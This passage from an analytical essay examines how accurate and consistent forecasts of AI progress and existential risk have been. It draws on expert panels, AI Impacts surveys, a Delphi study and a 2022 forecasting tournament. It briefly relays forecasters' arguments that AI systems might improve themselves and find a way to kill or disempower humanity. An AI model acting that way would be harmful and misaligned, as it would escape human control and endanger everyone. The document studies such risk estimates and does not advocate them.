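The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts on a larger scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make forecasts about AI every month. Tetlock, a leading advocate of numerical forecasts, and Narayanan, a leading critic of using them to estimate extinction risk, co-wrote the paper.

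Early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel resemble Steinhardt's. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same people will answer many more questions, so any lasting bias should become visible. The record is still short, though, and some of the most important questions concern 2030 or 2040.

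The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those of most AI companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an excellent record on short-term questions) in 2047. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050.

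If experts have underestimated how quickly AI improves on benchmarks, these dates may be too late as well. But the panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could beat every forecast on mathematics tests and still be a poor lawyer or manager, so forecasters can't use the benchmark errors to work out how many years to subtract from 2050.

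The wording also needs care because the question is partly about what panellists will think. A forecast that 20% of a panel will say progress was rapid is different from a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If the panellists all eventually agree, the share will be either 0% or 100%, and the first forecast will be wrong. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its launch report because it had misdescribed another question of this kind.

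Other recent forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic later reported, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. That was eight months after the six-month deadline, at a company with strong reasons to use the tool heavily. The figure is also self-reported, and it measures Claude's share of the code rather than its share of programmers' work.

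Amodei was too early, but anyone who dismissed his prediction would have been further off. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. A sceptic who predicted 10% for May 2026 would have missed by at least 70 percentage points.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues described AI systems that would match the best human programmers by March 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the systems that match the best programmers would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

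That delay is small compared with the one in Simon's forecast, and the 2027 timeline was meant as a plausible course of events, not as the authors' average expectation. The authors also graded their own work early, which most of the futurists in Muehlhauser's review never did. But authors who grade themselves can choose what to measure and how to read vague passages. Being roughly right about 2025 also doesn't show that they are right about superintelligence, which is the more important part of the scenario and has no trend to extend.

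In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts for years, recorded predictions for the end of 2025. She later reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, where the best score rose from about 2% to 24% a week after her prediction.

Her revenue forecast was much too low. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the starting figure she was given, which a friend who looked into it thought should have been closer to $6.4 billion. With the same growth rate, that starting figure would have produced a forecast of about $24 billion, which is still too low.

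### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Many people who follow AI believe that experts underestimate how fast systems will improve on tests, but expect those improvements to change the world sooner than they do. Wise's finding about the effects of technology makes this plausible, since effects depend on customers, laws and habits as well as on engineering. Hinton's prediction about radiologists fits this pattern very well, but the recent cases fit it less well.

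| Forecast | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contests, for 2022 | MATH and MMLU scores | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contests, for 2022 | Altered images | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Recent benchmarks | Too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Benchmarks | Mostly too high |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Measurable progress of several kinds | Too high |
| Hinton, for 2021 | Replacing radiologists | Too high |
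| Amodei, for 2025 | AI-written code | Too high |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Company revenue | Too low |

There is good evidence that groups of forecasters underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated progress on several of them. But Cotra overestimated benchmark progress, and described her results as the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Forecasters who try to correct for a known bias can eliminate or even reverse it, and she may have overcorrected because everyone had already seen scores jump several times.

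The other half rests on very few cases. Hinton and Amodei made public statements that people repeat because they are bold. Cotra's revenue forecast erred in the other direction, although revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's practical effects, since a company may buy AI tools long before they change how it works.

The differences in the table may also reflect who made the forecasts more than what the forecasts were about. Steinhardt's forecasters and the expert panel answered questions that someone else had chosen, and their forecasts were mostly too low. Hinton, Amodei and *AI 2027* volunteered predictions of dramatic change, which were too high. Someone who expected little to happen would have had less reason to announce a prediction. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions about both benchmarks and practical effects, as the Forecasting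 Research Institute has begun to do.

Even a firm pattern wouldn't show whether estimates of extinction are too high or too low. The two hypothetical forecasters both gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within a decade, but they put the chance of extinction after that at 20% and 2%, so their overall estimates were 10% and 1%. If they raise the 50% to 80% because of the record on benchmarks, their overall estimates rise to 16% and 1.6%. If they then halve the chance of extinction after superintelligence arrives, because the slow arrival of practical effects suggests people would have more time to respond, their overall estimates fall to 8% and 0.8%, which is slightly below where they began and still a factor of ten apart.

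Faster progress could also affect the second step in either direction, by leaving less time to learn how to control AI systems or by giving safety researchers better tools. Scores on MATH don't indicate which effect is more likely.

Tetlock's experts were wrong about 15% of the events they had almost ruled out. People who say that extinction has almost no chance could also be wrong, but the 15% doesn't show how likely that is. Tetlock's questions offered three outcomes that, unlike extinction, all happen fairly often, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

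*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, alongside smaller harms such as losses from cybercrime. The panellists' accuracy on the smaller harms will be useful to know, but titotal's terrorism example is a reason not to infer much from it about their accuracy on catastrophes. In the same post as her benchmark results, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. Her forecasts had been too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue, but those errors don't show whether the 0.5% should have been 0.05% or 5%.

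## What AI researchers' survey answers reveal about their consistency

Researchers can also look for errors without waiting for any outcome, by comparing forecasts with one another. If two of a forecaster's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, but this is one of the few tests that anyone can run today on forecasts of human-level AI and extinction. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers suit it well because they include differently framed questions about nearly the same thing.

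### How the 2023 survey worked

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the response rate as 15%.

Most questions went to a random share of the participants, and many had more than one wording. Because the wordings were assigned at random, the groups that saw each one should have held almost the same beliefs on average. A large difference between their answers therefore probably comes from the wording.

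On questions about dates, each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. One person might say that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate the probability they would give to the milestone arriving by any year. They then averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

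The date when participants' average probability for a milestone reaches 50% may not be any participant's own 50% date. If half of the participants gave the milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would reach 50% in 2047, though no participant gave it a 50% chance by then.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Some participants gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The instructions for both questions were to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

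| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in the 2023 survey answers it comes 69 years later.

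Some of the gap could be reasonable. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who answered the other question could allow for wars or other disasters. But this can't explain much of the gap. The 2023 curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points gives roughly 15% in 2047, when HLMI is at 50%. For disruption alone to lower 50% to 15%, researchers would have to see about a 70% chance of a disaster that prevented full automation by 2047. A 10% chance of such a disaster would lower the 50% only to 45%, which would delay the date by years rather than decades.

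Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation, writing that the later date also requires economic deployment. That would justify a long delay, since employers can take decades to adopt a technology, but it contradicts the wording of the question. Participants may have made the same mistake. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this is possible, based on their experience of testing the questions. They also suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Either misreading would help explain the gap, but the two answers would still be inconsistent.

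The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work. Thinking about difficult jobs may have led them to give later dates for full automation. That could make 2116 the more considered answer, since someone asked about "every task" may not think of surgery.

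However, participants also estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level during their time in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that participants gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. But these estimates come from the same population of researchers as the forecasts, and an area such as image recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

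Perhaps a few years of the gap are defensible, but the rest means that at least one of the dates is a badly wrong answer to the question asked, and the survey can't show which. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast. That stops readers from quoting only the date they prefer, but a compromise between two contradictory answers isn't necessarily more accurate than either.

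### Wording effects

Half of the participants received a list of probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received a list of periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Both formats describe the same curve, so the choice between them should make no difference. But the 50% point came after 17 years (about 2040) for the participants who gave years, and after 34 years (about 2057) for those who gave probabilities.

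In the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, participants who were given periods and asked for probabilities predicted later dates than those who were given probabilities and asked for numbers of years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on their decision to split the participants evenly.

The answers about extinction contain a smaller contradiction. About half of the participants gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another group gave the probability of the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only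 one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together.

The contradiction is probably less serious than the doubling makes it look. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. The answer format may have a larger effect than the wording of the question. AI Impacts asks for percentages, and in the survey of college graduates that titotal cites, answers given as percentages were vastly higher than answers in the form "1 in X".

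Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines omitted the survey's mention of disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, and presented the median answer as the view of the whole field.

### The 13-year shift

The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the previous six years, it had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Grace and colleagues tested the change among participants who gave years for fixed probabilities and found that chance was very unlikely to explain it (p = 0.0001). Researchers had most likely changed their minds, after a year in which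 OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Changing one's mind isn't a sign of bad calibration. A forecaster who gives a candidate 40% and then 60% after a surprising debate may be perfectly calibrated, and one who never moves may simply be ignoring the news. The 2022 forecast was also very wide, reaching 10% in 2029 and 50% only in 2060. The year 2047 was well inside that range, so the shift doesn't show that the range was too narrow. (Individual researchers may still have been overconfident, because an average of many narrow curves in different places is wide.)

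Repeated shifts in the same direction would be more worrying. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to lead her to an earlier date should give that date now, so a long run of moves towards earlier dates would suggest that researchers react too slowly to evidence. The surveys' forecasts have moved earlier three times so far, by one year, 13 years and, in the December 2024 survey, five years. This is only weak evidence of slow reaction, because three moves that were each equally likely to go either way would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

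Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers in later surveys gave 15 a later date and three an earlier one. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that can do everything moved 14 years closer. It would be odd for a person to hold both views without an explanation. They aren't strictly inconsistent, though, because the date for machines that can do everything depends on the hardest tasks, which may not be among the 18.

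From 2022 to 2023, by contrast, the expected dates for HLMI and the tasks both came forward, HLMI's by 13 years and those for 32 tasks by an average of one year. But researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so their dates could not have come forward as far.

The combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but this doesn't show whether it became more accurate. The new date is closer if HLMI arrives in 2035 but further off if it arrives in 2090. The 13-year shift is also smaller than the 17-year difference between the two question formats, though even the 2023 date from the format that produced later answers was earlier than the combined 2022 date.

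### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2098.

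Between 2023 and 2024, the gap between the expected waits for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation shrank from 69 years to 56. But in both years, participants expected full automation to take about four times as long as HLMI (93 years against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024).

On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Much of the difference is probably due to respondents favouring round numbers. When Portfolio combines all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so slightly fewer such answers would have lowered the median. Reports that researchers' fear of extinction has doubled therefore rely on the median, the more fragile of the two figures.

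SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10% and a mean of about 18% for the survey. Hanania adds that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. Portfolio similarly reports that 26% of participants gave at least 25%.

Hanania's figures imply that about three quarters of the participants put the risk at 1% or more, so his conclusion that the field can't agree on anything goes a little too far. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject such surveys as a guide to policy, would take a risk of that size seriously if the estimate were well founded. But researchers who read the same journals gave answers that differ by a factor of 25 or more, and most of those answers must be far from whatever estimate the evidence best supports.

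Participants seem less worried than their probability estimates would suggest. About 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% did for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These answers can all be consistent, because the concern question covered only the next thirty years and a person can give a disaster a 10% chance while thinking about it less often than about fake videos.

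The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the 2042 forecast doesn't reflect what researchers thought in September 2026. The leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because their staff now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to survey.

### Who didn't answer

The response rate fell from 17% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that many researchers who see little risk may never have opened the survey. If so, respondents would be more alarmed than the field as a whole.

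If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as others to reply in 2024, the 51% of participants who gave such answers would represent only 34% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and the true median would be below 10%. If they were three times as likely to reply, the share would be 26%. A difference in response rates could therefore easily change the median, but it would have to be extreme for worried researchers to be a tiny minority.

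AI Impacts has good evidence against a very large self-selection effect in its 2023 survey. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", it paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

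Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is the most useful test of whether people who joined to warn the world about AI skewed the results, because these participants are unlikely to have had that motive. Only about 10% of all participants said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

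That test can't detect researchers who refused to take part because they find the subject silly. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, the true median would be roughly the participants' 45th percentile. In 2023 that percentile was still 5%. In 2024, only 51% of participants answered 10% or more, so the same correction would push the median just below 10%.

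Some groups were also less likely to reply. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner and give higher risks, so their lower participation would make the survey's timelines too long and its risk estimates too low. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part.

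*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI and existential risk. Before the event, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Much stronger self-selection probably helps explain the audience's answers, since these people had chosen to attend. The researchers' lower mean suggests that AI Impacts didn't simply collect the views of people like these.

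### The Delphi study and its thresholds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

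The study counts an outcome as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Carlsmith reckons that $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and human extinction would involve about 8,000 times as many deaths as the study's threshold. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts results, which look far less alarming despite having no five-year deadline.

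The thresholds also don't match one another. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each death at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse of democracy might belong with a hundred million deaths instead. Two experts who both said 15% might have had different events in mind, one a pandemic and the other a costly wave of cyberattacks, so a reader can't tell from that figure how likely either expert thought mass death was.

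NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the study as a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm, as if the experts had given a single overall estimate. Their 24 separate figures imply very different totals, depending on how the risks are related. Suppose 18 of the risks have a 10% chance each and the other six have 5%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

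1 − (0.90^18 × 0.95^6) ≈ 89%

If the risks all tended to occur together, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the chance of the most likely risk. The categories do overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. The experts could have believed either total, or something in between, and asking them directly for the chance of any catastrophe would be a good test of their consistency.

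Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%. The five-year deadline makes the forecasts easier to check than a p(doom). By the end of 2030 people should know whether an AI-enabled attack has killed a million people, but they may still disagree about whether AI caused a $100 billion loss or whether democracy has collapsed.

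## Whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term risk

Most AI researchers who answer surveys have no record as forecasters. An official might therefore prefer to ask about extinction risk among people who have done well on questions with known answers. This would help only if skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the only large study that asked the same people for both kinds of forecast.

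### The tournament of 2022

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but her own table has 88 superforecasters.) The organisers asked 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100.

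Over four stages, participants worked in teams and revised their own forecasts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could score forecasts for years after 2030 in time to pay participants, so they earned rewards on those questions by predicting the other participants' answers.

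The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
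| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. Only about thirty AI experts answered these questions, so a different sample of experts could easily have given somewhat different medians.

The superforecasters took AI risk more seriously than one might infer from their 0.38% estimate. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats.

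In the teams' summaries, people with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. People with high estimates replied that AI systems might improve themselves until they found a way, and might need to succeed only once.

A survey after the tournament helps show how much of the gap came from different views about when AGI will arrive. Participants estimated the chance of extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% without that assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. So even when both groups assumed the same deadline for AGI, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The medians for extinction by 2200 were much closer, at 3% for superforecasters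 and 7% for experts.

The increases probably overstate the effect of AGI, because the later question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament.

### Four months without agreement

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

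The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster who expects superintelligence in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence, but it shows only that worried participants misjudged their colleagues, not that they misjudged AI.

The format may also have hindered discussion. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime, and feeling no connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

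A commenter also suspected that experts who volunteer to debate existential risk for months are unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the organisers had recruited on the movement's online forum. This is a good reason not to treat 3% as the view of AI experts in general. But the figure is consistent with AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, whose median was 5% for a broader outcome that included permanent disempowerment.

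Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement may come from a general attitude to danger, or from how people use small numbers. The same project included the survey of college graduates that titotal cites, in which "1 in X" answers were vastly lower than percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, guessed that the wording affects experts and superforecasters less, but had no test results to support this.

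### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports scores for the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by the middle of 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

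| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives the experts a figure about 65 times as large as the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, anyone who had thought the two groups equally reliable on AI progress would now favour the experts by 65 to 1.

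But the four results all came from rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. If the questions had depended on a single development, the average ratio between the groups, roughly 2.5 to 1, would be a fairer guide than 65 to 1.

An error about the speed of AI progress also does not translate directly into an error about extinction. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% even assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by then, and changed nothing else, their estimate would still be a third of the experts' original 3%.

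On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Although the AI and climate experts were different people, this pattern leaves open whether the AI experts knew more than the superforecasters or just shared the climate experts' tendency to expect rapid progress.

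Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

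Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

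A median improves on individuals because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors cancel. It can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as the participants did about AI.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views on extinction.

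This is a weaker result than it sounds, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* says it takes about 100 different questions to distinguish reliably between people who are consistently accurate and people who made some lucky guesses. Suppose luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in the tournament scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear in the data as

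0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 150 participants, chance alone produces correlations between about -0.16 and 0.16 in 95% of samples. The study could therefore have missed a modest link, but it would probably have detected a strong one, since a true correlation of 0.6 would have appeared as 0.3.

The scores also combine questions on different subjects. A participant who expects rapid change would do better on the AI questions and worse on those about hydrogen and carbon capture, so her overall score would be a poor measure of her judgement of AI. Scoring only the AI questions would be more relevant, but there are far too few of them to measure anyone's skill.

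Even a precise correlation of zero wouldn't show that skill fails to carry over. Suppose the right figure for extinction is 1%. Skilled forecasters might all give estimates between 0.5% and 2%, while unskilled ones range from 0.02% to 50%, with as many too low as too high. Both groups would have a median of 1%, but the skilled forecasters would be much closer to the truth. Researchers could look for this pattern by checking whether the most accurate participants agree more closely with one another. The correlation does show that the first 38 results give an official no reason to prefer high or low estimates.

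People with excellent records also disagree outside the tournament. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that the contest-winning team Samotsvety and the Metaculus community both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that their own estimate was also high. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine "expert forecasters" who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Choosing a different group of proven forecasters can therefore change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

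Asking additional ordinary questions wouldn't settle whom to trust about extinction, because two participants could score almost equally on them and still differ enormously on rare disasters, like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasters F and G.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to encourage careful forecasts on questions nobody can resolve. Researchers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and report their best guesses, her best strategy is to do the same.

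Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could agree on zero without any thought, on 100 million after a quick internet search, or on 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that careful work leads to the same answer, they have to do it too in order to match her. The method therefore depends on choosing at least some people who care about the truth.

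It also depends on forecasters not expecting others to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is t and she expects the other team's median to be m. She cares about reporting the truth with weight a, and the prize has weight r. She will choose the forecast f that minimises

a(f − t)² + r(f − m)²

The answer is a weighted average of the two numbers:

f = (a × t + r × m) / (a + r)

If she expects the other team to agree with her, she reports what she believes. If she thinks the risk is 1% but expects the others to say 5%, and she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 4%. A larger prize would move her report closer to 5%, a figure she believes is too high.

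The method will not expose an error that everyone shares without noticing, because they will all report what they believe, match one another closely and receive the reward.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. One group could win money for accuracy under the Brier score, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters.

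That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because these forecasters could look up recent data and were predicting less than four weeks ahead.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had also asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many American deaths each of 13 Covid-19 policies would prevent, from mask mandates to a $20 billion vaccine prize. The teams ranked the policies in very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams had ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among the single policies, and several later studies found little evidence that such orders worked better than other measures.

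The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which can be checked against the outcome. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The reported 2020 figure was close to their 75th percentile, so that miss wasn't terrible, but no one could have told from the two teams' agreement about policies that both would underestimate deaths.

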